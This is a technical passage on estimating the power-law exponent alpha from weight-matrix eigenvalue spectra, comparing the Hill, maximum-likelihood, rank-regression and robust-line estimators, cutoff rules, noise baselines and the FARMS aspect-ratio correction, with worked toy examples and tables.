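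WeightWatcher has an option to remove what it calls fingers, a few eigenvalues that stand apart at the far end of the spectrum. Since version 0.6.3.1 the correction applies only if it lowers alpha by 1 or more. Removing the largest eigenvalue raises alpha if the cutoff stays the same. In the toy layer with a cutoff of 2, removing the largest eigenvalue, 12, raises alpha from 2.36 to 2.66. With the plain formula, alpha can therefore fall by that much only if the search chooses a lower cutoff once the outliers are gone. In effect, the correction applies to layers in which a few extreme values had pushed the cutoff too high. From version 0.6.4 the output column `num_fingers` gives the number of such eigenvalues.

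A truncated fit adds a column called `Lambda` to the output, which gives the rate of the exponential decay, not an eigenvalue. The alpha from this fit is close but not identical to the alpha from an ordinary fit. WeightWatcher's instructions recommend relying on `Lambda` when the truncated alpha is below 2. They also say that the ordinary fit tends to overestimate alpha in layers with truncated tails.

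The remaining columns in the layer table describe the matrix or its spectrum in other ways:

| Column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `N`, `M`, `Q` | Dimensions of the matrix and their ratio |
| `alpha`, `D` | Fitted exponent and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance |
| `log_norm`, `log_spectral_norm` | Logarithms of the total size of the weights and of the largest eigenvalue |
| `alpha_weighted` | Alpha times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue |
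| `log_alpha_norm` | Logarithm of the sum of the eigenvalues, each raised to the power alpha |
| `stable_rank` | Size of the whole spectrum relative to the largest eigenvalue |
| `mp_softrank` | Upper edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur bulk divided by the largest eigenvalue |
| `num_spikes` | Number of eigenvalues outside that bulk |
| `rand_distance` | Distance between the layer's spectrum and that of its shuffled version |
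| `num_rand_spikes`, `max_rand_eval` | Number of correlation traps, and the scale of the noise in the shuffled matrix |

The columns on the Marchenko–Pastur bulk need the `mp_fit` option, and those on the shuffled matrix need `randomize`. Neither option affects alpha. The plain average of alpha in the model summary gives a layer with 50 eigenvalues as much weight as one with 4,000, so one bad fit can noticeably shift the average of a small model. WeightWatcher's instructions suggest discarding any alpha above 8 as spurious. This removes the worst cases but keeps layers like the toy one, whose alpha was 2.32 at one checkpoint and 3.07 at the next.

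The plfit software implements the same method, but by default it rejects some candidate cutoffs because their signal is too weak. Its documentation warns that its results may therefore differ from those of powerlaw and the original Matlab code. Some published exponents may also come from fits with no cutoff search. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* reports that many researchers claim to use Clauset and colleagues' method when they have only applied the maximum-likelihood formula. Reproducing a published alpha requires the software version, the cutoff and the number of eigenvalues above it.

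## Top-k rules and straight-line fits

A researcher who adjusts training according to alpha has to recompute it for every layer, often hundreds of times in one run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov search is slow and its cutoff can jump between checkpoints, so papers on such training methods usually skip it and fit a fixed share of the largest eigenvalues. A much older shortcut is to plot the eigenvalues against their ranks on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. The results of both methods are called alpha, but they can differ a good deal from the value WeightWatcher gives.

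### The Hill estimator with k fixed in advance

Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and write λ₍₁₎ for the largest, λ₍₂₎ for the next, and so on. The Hill estimator uses the k largest and takes the next one as the cutoff:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\left(\lambda_{(i)}/\lambda_{(k+1)}\right)}.$$

Training papers label this value `PL_Alpha_Hill`. Without the leading 1, it is the Hill tail index.

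The Hill formula is the maximum-likelihood formula with a rank in place of a searched cutoff. The only other difference is that when the cutoff is itself an eigenvalue, maximum likelihood counts it among the n tail eigenvalues, although its log ratio is zero, and the Hill formula leaves it out. For the top half of the earlier toy layer, with eigenvalues 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4, maximum likelihood gave 1 + 5/2.42 = 3.07. Hill with k = 4 gives 1 + 4/2.42 = 2.65, the same as plfit's small-sample correction. In a tail of 1,000 eigenvalues, the two would differ by about 0.1% of alpha − 1.

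Some bias remains even if the tail is an exact power law. The mean log ratio is unbiased, but taking its reciprocal introduces bias. A formula in Clauset and colleagues implies that the estimate of alpha − 1 is too large on average by a factor of k/(k − 1), which is an excess of a third at k = 4 and about 1% at k = 100.

It helps to rewrite the sum in the Hill formula in terms of the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues:

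$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{\lambda_{(i)}}{\lambda_{(k+1)}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,\ln\frac{\lambda_{(i)}}{\lambda_{(i+1)}}.$$

For the five eigenvalues, this is 1 × 0.405 + 2 × 0.288 + 3 × 0.182 + 4 × 0.223, again 2.42. In a true power law, the gaps shrink with rank at the rate that gives all k terms the same expected value, 1/(alpha − 1). The estimator averages these terms, so each rank counts equally. Doubling the largest eigenvalue lowers an alpha of 2.3 by about 0.06 when k = 20 and by less than 0.001 when k = 2,048.

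### Choosing k

The standard error is again roughly (alpha − 1)/√k, so a small k gives a noisy estimate. A large k includes eigenvalues from the bulk, which need not follow the tail's power law. The density usually levels off towards the bulk, which lowers the estimated alpha.

Clauset and colleagues mention two rules of thumb from finance, the largest √n observations or the largest tenth. For a layer with 4,096 eigenvalues and an alpha of 2.3, they give:

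| Rule | k | Standard error of alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | 64 | 0.16 |
| Largest tenth | 410 | 0.06 |
| Largest half | 2,048 | 0.03 |

The usual check is a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k. If the tail follows a power law, the plot should have a flat stretch, and one reads alpha from it. For the toy layer's ten eigenvalues (12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8), the values are:

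| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | 3.47 | 3.04 | 2.96 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.21 | 2.20 | 2.21 | 2.19 |

The plot is flat from k = 6 onwards, but so short a plateau is only weak evidence that alpha is 2.2. The standard error there is 0.4 to 0.5, and neighbouring estimates share nearly all their data, so they would be similar anyway. Clauset and colleagues consider the method subjective and sensitive to noise in the tail, even with more data.

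Thamm and colleagues applied a variant of the Hill plot to real layers, averaging the inverse local slope of the cumulative distribution on logarithmic axes over windows of 20. For the second hidden layer of their 512-unit network, the curve has no plateau, although this is hard to see in the ordinary logarithmic plot of the same eigenvalues. Plots like this are part of their evidence that most of the tails they studied are not power laws. For such layers, the fitted exponent depends largely on the choice of k.

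### Half of the eigenvalues

Papers that set training parameters layer by layer use a much larger k than the rules from finance suggest. *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, 2023) sets k to half the number of eigenvalues, which puts the cutoff at the median. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction to train language models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. *AlphaDecay* (2025), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also uses a Hill value for each weight matrix.

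Zhou and colleagues gave up the Kolmogorov–Smirnov search because it made training unstable. The toy layer shows how this could happen. Its five largest eigenvalues were the same at both checkpoints in the previous section, yet alpha rose from 2.32 to 3.07 when the search moved its cutoff. With k = 5 at both checkpoints, alpha instead falls from 2.30 to 2.05, a change one third as large. A method that sets learning rates by alpha would therefore have adjusted this layer's rate in opposite directions under the two cutoff rules.

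Both groups compared the median with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov search and with a cutoff at the spectrum's peak. Zhou and colleagues, averaging over five random seeds, got the highest test accuracy with the median. In two small language models, He and colleagues found it as good as or better than the alternatives. These tests measured how well the trained networks performed, so they are good evidence that the median works for assigning learning rates, but they don't show that it gives a more accurate exponent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimator is not the best choice for fine-scale diagnosis and that they wanted a robust estimate more than a precise one.

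The median was also clearly faster. For ResNet18, a small image classifier, Zhou and colleagues needed 1.14 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) to compute all the exponents. Over 200 epochs, that adds 3.8 minutes to about an hour of training. Most of the unavoidable work is finding the eigenvalues, which takes on the order of M³ operations for an M × M layer, while even a naive cutoff search takes only about M². The search is probably slow in practice because the software repeats the whole fit for each candidate cutoff, and a better implementation might remove much of the difference.

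The median estimate is probably even steadier than its standard error suggests. The standard error formula treats eigenvalues as independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another and so are spaced much more evenly. Thamm and colleagues found that trained layers keep this even spacing, including layers of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19. In a stretch of the spectrum expected to contain 10 singular values, the variance of the actual number is about 0.9 under random matrix theory, compared with 10 for independent draws.

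But a steady number can still say little about the tail. Half of the eigenvalues is far more than the tail of most layers, so the estimate mainly describes the upper part of the bulk. One can see this by applying the rule to pure noise. For a large matrix of independent entries, the Marchenko–Pastur law fixes the median and the average log ratio above it, and therefore alpha:

| Noise matrix | Q | Average log ratio to the median | alpha with k at one half |
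|---|---|---|---|
| 768 by 768 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.12 |
| 2048 by 768 | 2.67 | 0.50 | 2.99 |
| 3072 by 768 | 4 | 0.41 | 3.45 |

None of these matrices has a power-law tail or any learned structure. The square one still has an alpha of 2.12, which would be close to ideal under HT-SR if it came from a proper tail fit. The usual thresholds for alpha therefore don't apply to this estimator.

He and colleagues found that in their model with 135 million parameters, the attention layers (which let the model relate words to one another) had lower alphas than the feed-forward layers from the first training step to the last. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of layer learn differently. However, the model's hidden width is 768 and its feed-forward layers expand this to 2,048, so its attention matrices would normally be square and its feed-forward matrices 2,048 by 768. If the weights start as independent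 noise, as they usually do, the estimator gives about 2.1 for the attention matrices and 3.0 for the feed-forward matrices before any learning. Some of the later difference may well come from learning, but one would have to subtract the noise values to know how much. For one attention matrix after ordinary training, they report an alpha of 2.01, only slightly below the value for noise.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the absolute value of alpha doesn't matter for their purpose, since their formula depends only on where a layer's alpha lies between the lowest and highest in the network. Multiplying all the alphas by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the learning rates unchanged. Errors that all layers share therefore don't affect the method, but an offset that depends on a layer's shape can still change the learning rates.

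### A cutoff at the peak of the spectrum

Another rule places the cutoff at the peak of the ESD histogram. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), again including Martin and Mahoney, adopted it for hundreds of language-processing models in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*. They used it to fit the exponentially truncated power law, which has two parameters, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov search took too long. They report that the peak rule was also more stable. They kept the search for ordinary power laws.

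Later papers call this rule "fix-finger", after a WeightWatcher option. The rule differs from the `fix_fingers='clip_xmax'` setting described earlier, which trims the top of the spectrum.

The rule excludes values below the peak because a power-law density decreases everywhere, so those values can't belong to the tail. But the density is nearly flat just past any smooth peak, whatever it does further out, so the fit includes a rounded shoulder, which tends to lower alpha. An exponentially truncated fit may work better because its extra parameter can account for some of the curvature.

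The peak also depends on how one draws the histogram. For a square noise matrix with unit variance, the density on a linear axis rises as the eigenvalues approach zero, so the peak lies at the smallest eigenvalues and the rule keeps almost all of them. With bins of equal width on a logarithmic axis, the peak moves to 2, half the value of the upper edge, and only 18% of the eigenvalues lie above it. A paper that uses the rule should state the axis and preferably the number of bins.

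### A line through the ranks

The straight-line method follows from the survival function. In a tail of n eigenvalues, the rank of an eigenvalue is the number at least as large as it, which is about n times the survival function. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln(\text{rank}) \approx \text{constant} - (\alpha - 1)\ln\lambda,$$

so the slope is again −(alpha − 1).

The same relation gives the exponent of an idealised layer without any fitting. Suppose the singular values fall exactly as rank to the power −s. The eigenvalues are their squares, so they fall as rank to the power −2s, and Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *HTMuon* that alpha is then 1 + 1/(2s). For s = 1/2, alpha is 2 and the kth eigenvalue is the largest divided by k.

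Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For the eigenvalues 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4, with ranks 1 to 5, the line of log rank against log eigenvalue has a slope of −1.48, which gives an alpha of 2.48. The line accounts for 99.3% of the variance in log rank, and the standard regression formula gives a standard error of only 0.07. But maximum likelihood gives an alpha of 3.07 for the same eigenvalues, more than eight of these standard errors higher.

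Clauset and colleagues also tried several line fits on their 10,000 simulated values, for which the true alpha is 2.5:

| Method | Estimated alpha | Stated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 1.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with logarithmic bins | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through a cumulative histogram with equal bins | 2.480 | 0.004 |
| Line through the ranks | 2.4869 | 0.0003 |
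| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 0.02 |

Fits to the density did very badly. In the far tail, most bins hold one value or none. Taking the logarithm exaggerates the noise in such small counts, and the logarithm of zero is undefined for empty bins. *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods* (2007) likewise describes fitting a line through the plotted distribution as the least reliable graphical method. For logarithmic bins, it found a bias of about 5%, whereas an earlier study had reported 29%. Binning can introduce errors in several ways, so the size of the error probably depends on how the binning is done.

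The line fitted to the ranks needs no bins, and its estimate is within 0.02 of the true value. Its main problem is that the error bar is far too small, since the estimate is about 44 of its own standard errors from the true value. The regression formula assumes that each point has independent noise, but ranks violate this because each cumulative count includes all the counts above it. If the largest few eigenvalues are unusually large by chance, a run of points moves together, and the line follows them smoothly.

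A high R² is poor evidence of a power law, since log-normal tails can look just as straight. Clauset and colleagues also object that the fitted survival function usually doesn't equal one at the cutoff, as it must to describe a proper distribution.

### Subtracting one half from the rank

The line through the ranks is also too shallow in small samples, even if the data follow a perfect power law. The gaps between the largest values show why. For a power law, the expected gap between the logarithms of the values at ranks i and i + 1 is 1/i, divided by alpha − 1. A straight line through the ranks would require ln((i + 1)/i) instead:

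| Ranks | Expected gap, times (alpha − 1) | Gap in ln(rank) | Gap in ln(rank − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 1.099 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.336 |

The gaps between the largest values are wider than the line predicts, which flattens the slope and lowers alpha. Subtracting one half from each rank brings the predicted gaps much closer to the actual ones.

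Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, proved that one half is the best amount to subtract. If one subtracts γ from every rank, the relative bias of the slope is approximately

$$\frac{(2\gamma - 1)(\ln n)^2}{4n},$$

which vanishes at γ = 1/2. For plain ranks and n = 50, the formula predicts a slope that is 7.7% too shallow. Their simulation with a true slope of 1 (an alpha of 2) gave an average of 0.924, almost exactly as predicted. With the correction the average was 1.011. At n = 500, the plain slope was still 2.2% too shallow.

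They also derived the correct standard error, √(2/n) times the slope. In the simulation with 50 values, the plain slope varied by 0.185 from sample to sample, but the regression formula gave 0.024. For the corrected fit, their formula gave 0.202, close to the actual spread of 0.199. For the 10,000 values that Clauset and colleagues simulated, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.021 for the line through the ranks, about 70 times the stated error.

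Subtracting one half from each rank changes the slope for the five eigenvalues to −2.01 and raises alpha from 2.48 to 3.01, with a corrected standard error of 1.27. The estimate is now close to the maximum-likelihood one, but the standard error is too large for the agreement to mean much.

Gabaix and Ibragimov's error formula still assumes independent data. In their simulations of time series where each value depended strongly on the one before, the plain slope for 50 values had a spread of 0.52, about twice what the formula gives. The eigenvalues of a weight matrix depend on one another differently, through repulsion, so the formula could overstate or understate the error for them.

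### When a line might be better

Maximum likelihood is more precise than least squares if every value in the fit belongs to the power law. For large samples, the least-squares estimate then has twice the variance. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, argue that the usual problem is a cutoff set too low, which this comparison doesn't account for.

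The Hill estimator is equivalent, apart from a small-sample factor, to fitting a line that passes through the cutoff point and gives the smaller values much more weight. With 10,000 values, the smallest fifth carries about 90% of the weight, and those are the values most likely to come from below the true start of the power law. Ordinary least squares weights all the points equally, so they should distort its fit less.

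To test this, they simulated data with a power law above 50 and an exponential distribution below, then fitted everything above 5. Both methods were biased, but the Hill estimator was more biased, and it did worse relative to the line fit as the sample grew. They also make their line pass through the cutoff point, which cuts the variance penalty from 100% to 25%, and derive an exact correction for the line fit's small-sample bias. They recommend reporting both estimates because one can rarely tell whether a tail is an exact power law.

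This is a reasonable argument for weight spectra, where eigenvalues from the bulk easily get into the fit, but the toy layer doesn't show the benefit. Santos and Cajueiro's corrected line gives an alpha of 2.77 for the five largest eigenvalues and 2.28 for all ten. The Hill value with the same cutoffs falls from 2.65 to 2.19, so alpha − 1 drops by 28% with both methods. Ten points are too few to settle the question, and the comparison would be easy to run on real layers.

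### Theil–Sen and Huber lines

Robust regression limits the influence of outliers. One such method, Theil–Sen, computes the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. For example, five eigenvalues form ten pairs, here with slopes between −1.00 and −1.71. The median is −1.47, so alpha is 2.47. A tail of 2,048 eigenvalues has about 2.1 million pairs, still a manageable number.

Huber regression penalises small distances from the line by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, which reduces the influence of distant points. With the usual threshold, all five points count as close to the line, so the result is 2.48, the same as with least squares.

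Robust line fits protect against a few strange eigenvalues, such as one enormous outlier above an otherwise regular tail. Whether that protection is desirable depends on the question, because HT-SR treats the largest eigenvalues as the most informative. Robust fits also don't correct the bias from using plain ranks, and subtracting one half from each rank raises the Theil–Sen alpha to 2.82. They are of limited help against the bulk, which bends a whole section of the plot.

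Few studies of weight spectra seem to use any of these line fits. Martin and Mahoney used maximum likelihood from the start. Zhou et al. and He et al. compared cutoffs but not regression methods. Thamm et al. came closest by averaging local slopes, but they did this to check for a power law, not to assign each layer an exponent. Theil–Sen and Huber fits have not become common for weight spectra, if anyone has used them at all.

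### The same eigenvalues under each estimator

Here are the estimates for the toy layer, first from its five largest eigenvalues and then from all ten. Every fit in a column uses the same numbers:

| Estimator | Five largest | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.07 | 2.32 |
| Least squares, rank − 1/2 | 3.01 | 2.40 |
| Santos and Cajueiro's corrected line | 2.77 | 2.28 |
| Hill, smallest value as cutoff | 2.65 | 2.19 |
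| Least squares, plain ranks | 2.48 | 2.13 |
| Theil–Sen, plain ranks | 2.47 | 2.07 |

With five eigenvalues, the highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.60. This gap is smaller than the standard error of any single estimate, but it comes from the choice of formula, because the data are identical. If someone measured one checkpoint by maximum likelihood and the next with a Theil–Sen line, alpha would appear to fall from 3.07 to 2.47 in a layer that had not changed. With hundreds of eigenvalues in the tail, the formulas would agree much more closely, but the cutoff would still matter, as the difference between the columns suggests.

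Values of alpha from different estimators should therefore never be compared, whether across layers, checkpoints or whole models. Thresholds have the same limitation, since a rule such as "below 2 is too low" holds at most for the estimator that produced it. With k fixed at one half, layers of different shapes are hard to compare even when the same estimator is used.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov search also has a bias. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical paper that Martin co-wrote, reports that it tends to set the cutoff too high. The paper tested this in small networks by keeping only the part of the weights above the cutoff and measuring how much the error changed. The error changed more with this cutoff than with one based on the paper's theory, though the theory-based cutoff tends to be too low.

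The last table compares the methods. Its cost column leaves out the eigenvalues themselves, which every method needs.

| Estimator | Cutoff rule | Cost | Stability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood with search | Smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | High, one fit per candidate | Can jump between checkpoints | Cutoff often too high; short tails |
| Hill, small k | Largest √n or largest tenth | Very low | Noisy | Slightly high at very small k |
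| Hill, k at one half | Median eigenvalue | Very low | High | Mostly measures the bulk; depends on matrix shape |
| Fit from the peak | Highest point of the histogram | Low for a plain power law | Good in reported use | Includes the shoulder; depends on the bins |
| Least squares, plain ranks | Chosen separately | Low | Less precise than likelihood for an exact power law | Alpha too low in small samples; error bars far too small |
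| Least squares, rank − 1/2 | Chosen separately | Low | Similar to plain ranks | Little for an exact power law; bulk if the cutoff is low |
| Theil–Sen or Huber line | Chosen separately | Low to moderate | Resists single outliers | Same rank bias unless corrected; may discount the largest eigenvalues |

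## When the fitted exponent misleads

Every estimator returns an alpha for any list of positive eigenvalues, whether or not they follow a power law. Alpha can also change for reasons unrelated to training, such as the size and shape of the matrix or a single outlying eigenvalue. The weights alone are enough to check for most of these errors.

### Tails that are not power laws

For the ImageNet classifiers in their 2018 study, Martin and Mahoney compared the power law with four alternatives: a truncated power law, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a log-normal. The plain power law fitted best in all 22 layers with an alpha of 2.19 or more, and the truncated power law fitted best in the other 10, which all had an alpha of 2.18 or less. So the layers with the smallest alphas, which are close to ideal according to HT-SR, are also the ones whose tails fall off faster than a power law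 at the far end.

The best of five candidates may still fit badly. Thamm and colleagues therefore also tested the power law on its own, with a procedure from Clauset and colleagues:

1. Fit the layer and record D.
2. Generate 2,500 synthetic data sets that follow the fitted power law, and repeat the fit on each.
3. Count the share of synthetic sets whose D is at least as large as the layer's. This share is the p-value.

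A small p-value means that a true power law would rarely fit so badly. They rejected the power law if the p-value was below 0.05 or if a likelihood-ratio test favoured the truncated version, and six of their eight layers failed. Six of the eight also appear in Martin and Mahoney's table, with exactly the same alphas:

| Layer | Eigenvalues | Alpha | D, Martin and Mahoney | p-value, Thamm and colleagues |
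|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first dense | 4,096 | 2.29 | 0.0527 | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet, second dense | 4,096 | 2.25 | 0.0372 | 0.0004 |
| AlexNet, final | 1,000 | 3.02 | 0.0186 | 0.999 |
| VGG19, first dense | 4,096 | 2.27 | 0.0247 | 0.0011 |
| VGG19, second dense | 4,096 | 2.19 | 0.0313 | 0.0007 |
| VGG19, final | 1,000 | 2.07 | 0.0368 | 0.059 |

Both groups find that comparing the plain and truncated power laws favours the truncated one only in VGG19's final layer. Their conclusions differ because only Thamm and colleagues checked whether the favoured form fits well enough.

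Thamm and colleagues' Hill plots for VGG19's final layer show a survival exponent of about 1 over a middle stretch of the tail and about 2 among the largest eigenvalues. Alpha is one more than the survival exponent, so it rises from about 2 to about 3, but the single fit gives 2.07. They conclude that the large singular values generally have no single tail index, and that alpha is at most a "heuristic tool" for telling spectra apart.

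Sample size explains part of the pattern. All four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues failed, and a test with that many points can detect deviations too small to matter in practice. The two layers that passed have 1,000 and 300 eigenvalues, so the test could have missed fairly large deviations there.

The p-value calculation also treats eigenvalues as independent. Real eigenvalues are spaced more evenly than independent draws, which should make D smaller than in the synthetic sets. This makes the rejections more convincing and the two passes less so. In AlexNet's final layer, nearly all the synthetic sets fit worse than the real one, as expected from unusually even spacing.

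The rejections matter less if alpha is only used to rank layers by the steepness of their spectra, since that doesn't require an exact power law. Assigning a layer to one of the universality classes from physics does require one, or at least a tail with a single stable exponent.

### Why a small D is not enough

If n tail eigenvalues follow a true power law and the cutoff is fixed, D exceeds about 1.1/√n only 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.11 for 100 eigenvalues, 0.035 for 1,000 and 0.017 for 4,000. Searching for the cutoff lowers the threshold somewhat. The second dense layer of AlexNet and the final layer of VGG19 have almost the same D, but their p-values are 0.0004 and 0.059, respectively. More tail eigenvalues in the AlexNet layer would explain the difference.

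Other distributions can also produce a small D. Suppose the eigenvalues follow a log-normal distribution, their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, and we fit a power law to the largest tenth. Even with unlimited data, D is only 0.038, about the same as in those two layers. The fitted alpha is 2.41, which looks healthy under HT-SR. But if we fit only the largest hundredth, alpha rises to 2.97, and it keeps rising with the cutoff because a log-normal distribution has no fixed tail exponent.

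A low D shows that the curve is close to the data over the fitted range. To support a power law, one also wants an adequate p-value, a comparison with other distributions, and an alpha that remains stable when the cutoff changes.

### Truncated fits for language models

For language models, Yang and colleagues preferred the exponentially truncated power law. Ye (2023), in *Greedy Ordering of Layer Weight Matrices in Transformers Improves Translation*, reports that they found this fit more strongly linked to test performance than a plain power law or an exponential. The decay rate tracked translation quality best.

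The notation can mislead here. Ye writes the density as

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\beta} e^{-\alpha x},$$

so alpha is the decay rate (WeightWatcher's `Lambda`) and beta is the power-law exponent. Anyone comparing values across papers has to check which parameter they are looking at.

Unlike the exponent, the decay rate depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight divides the rate by four, and dividing the correlation matrix by N multiplies the rate by N. Comparing decay rates therefore requires a common normalisation.

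Another option is to describe the whole spectrum instead of only its tail. Wilson and colleagues fit Hodgkinson and colleagues' heavy-tailed generalisation of the Marchenko–Pastur law to the final layers of the image classifier ResNet50 and the language model Pythia-12B. This method avoids having to choose a cutoff but requires more parameters, and its heaviness parameters are not interchangeable with alpha.

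### Matrices too small to show their tail

Even when theory predicts a power law, a matrix of realistic size may not show it clearly. The matrices that Martin and Mahoney used to test the link between mu and alpha had M = 1,000, Q = 2 and independent entries from a Pareto distribution, which is an exact power law. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov search recovered the theoretical alpha only for the heaviest tails:

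| mu of the entries | Alpha expected in a very large matrix | Result of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Below 2 | Close to theory |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | Drifts well away from theory |
| Above 4 | No power-law tail | No reliable value |

The drift arises because the tail covers too narrow a range of eigenvalues. In the theory they use, the largest eigenvalue grows with the matrix dimension M as M^(4/mu − 1) for mu between 2 and 4. Ignoring constant factors, this gives 63 for mu = 2.5 and M = 1,000, but only 10 for mu = 3 and 2.7 for mu = 3.5. A tail that covers less than one power of ten is too short to show much of a straight line on a log-log plot. In their plots for a slightly taller matrix, the spectrum is straight over five powers of ten for mu = 1, while for mu = 5 almost nothing lies beyond the bulk.

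The error also depends on the shape of the matrix. It grows as Q increases when M is fixed, and as Q decreases when N is fixed.

Based on these simulations, Martin and Mahoney trusted the estimator only for alphas between about 1.5 and 3.5. Many published values lie above that range. A difference between alphas of 2.2 and 2.8 may be meaningful, but one between 4.5 and 5.5 is much harder to interpret.

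The simulated matrices have heavy-tailed entries and trained ones mostly don't, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how large the error is in a trained layer.

### Alpha on pure noise

A matrix of independent, light-tailed noise has no power-law tail. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, points out that the Marchenko–Pastur law has a bounded range, so the spectrum at initialization offers no reference value for a tail exponent. The formulas return a number anyway. For a large noise matrix, it depends on Q and on the share of eigenvalues in the fit:

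| Eigenvalues in the fit | Alpha, Q = 1 | Alpha, Q = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest half | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest tenth | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Largest hundredth | 30 | 50 |

Alpha rises steeply as the cutoff nears the upper edge of the spectrum because the spectrum ends abruptly there. The eigenvalues above the cutoff become nearly equal, so their average log ratio to the cutoff approaches zero, which makes alpha grow without limit.

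The Kolmogorov–Smirnov search tends to move the cutoff toward the upper edge of the spectrum because it minimizes D, the distance between the data above the cutoff and the fitted power law. In a large square noise matrix, D is about 0.17 for the largest half of the eigenvalues, 0.13 for the largest tenth and 0.12 for the largest hundredth. In a finite matrix, the search stops before the edge because a very short tail has too few eigenvalues to match a smooth curve closely, which raises D. The fitted alpha is usually large, but its exact value is not predictable.

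This fits the rule of thumb in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) that alphas above roughly 5 or 6 are random-like, though the paper notes that the boundary can depend on Q. The rule applies when the cutoff is chosen by search, not when it is set at the median.

Shuffling the layer's entries and fitting the shuffled matrix with the same settings, repeated a few times, gives a baseline for alpha. If the original layer's alpha is nearly the same as this baseline, it is weak evidence about training.

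### The shape of the matrix

Alphas from layers of different shapes are not directly comparable, as the noise table suggests. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in ResNet34 and VGG19, the usual Hill estimate was much higher in some layers than in others even though none had been trained. Widening the network, which makes the final layer's matrix taller, raised that layer's alpha further.

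For example, the final layer of a ResNet18 that classifies images into 100 categories has a 512 by 100 weight matrix, so its aspect ratio Q is 5.12. With the power-law fit's cutoff at the median eigenvalue, a purely random matrix of this shape gives an alpha of about 3.8, compared with 2.1 for a square one. A training method that treats high alphas as a sign of undertraining would raise this layer's learning rate merely because of its shape.

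Hu and colleagues propose a correction called FARMS, for fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling:

1. Choose one window shape for all layers. Square windows worked best in their tests.
2. Slide the window across the weight matrix to obtain several submatrices, which may overlap.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each submatrix's correlation matrix.
4. Pool these eigenvalues into one list and compute the Hill estimate from it.

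For convolutional layers, the method separates the positions inside the filter (nine for a 3 by 3 filter) and takes windows from each. For each window location, it pools the eigenvalues from all filter positions and computes one alpha. It then averages the alphas across locations.

In the untrained networks, FARMS gave nearly the same alpha for every layer, and the value no longer changed with width. This is the most direct evidence for the correction, because we know that alpha should not differ between untrained layers.

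They also used FARMS inside three existing methods that depend on alpha. Zhou and colleagues' method sets learning rates, AlphaPruning deletes more weights from layers with a larger alpha, and the third method adjusts learning rates when fine-tuning models of fluid flow. Yaoqing Yang co-wrote both the FARMS paper and Zhou and colleagues' paper.

| Test | Usual alpha | FARMS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, accuracy | 79.03% | 79.35% |
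| ResNet34, accuracy | 79.81% | 80.07% |
| VGG16, accuracy | 74.87% | 75.16% |
| VGG19, accuracy | 73.89% | 74.03% |
| LLaMA-7B with 70% of weights deleted, perplexity | 18.66 | 18.53 |
| LLaMA-7B with 80% of weights deleted, perplexity | 96.02 | 79.42 |
| Fluid-flow model, relative error | 0.01078 | 0.01017 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Both LLaMA rows use SparseGPT to choose which weights to delete.)

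The accuracy gains are small, between 0.14 and 0.32 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points. The much larger pruning gain comes from the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows, which scored 79.42. The others range from 80.14 to 99.23, and two are worse than the usual method. On the newer LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, FARMS raised perplexity in four of eight comparisons.

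FARMS also reduces the need to exclude certain layers. Zhou and colleagues' method normally leaves out the first and last layers, along with others that have few eigenvalues. Including them lowered VGG19's accuracy from 74.19% to 73.22%, but with FARMS, accuracy stayed stable or improved.

Cutting up a matrix also weakens the learned patterns that the method is meant to measure. If a pattern involves all the weights about equally, halving the matrix's height and width halves the pattern's singular value but lowers the edge of the noise only by a factor of 1.41. In small windows, a weak pattern can therefore become indistinguishable from the bulk, which may be why the smallest windows did worst in the pruning test.

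FARMS makes layers easier to compare, but alpha still has no absolute meaning, since square windows of pure noise also produce an alpha of about 2.1. Comparing only layers of the same shape, such as the same attention matrix in successive blocks, avoids the shape bias without subsampling.

### Correlation traps

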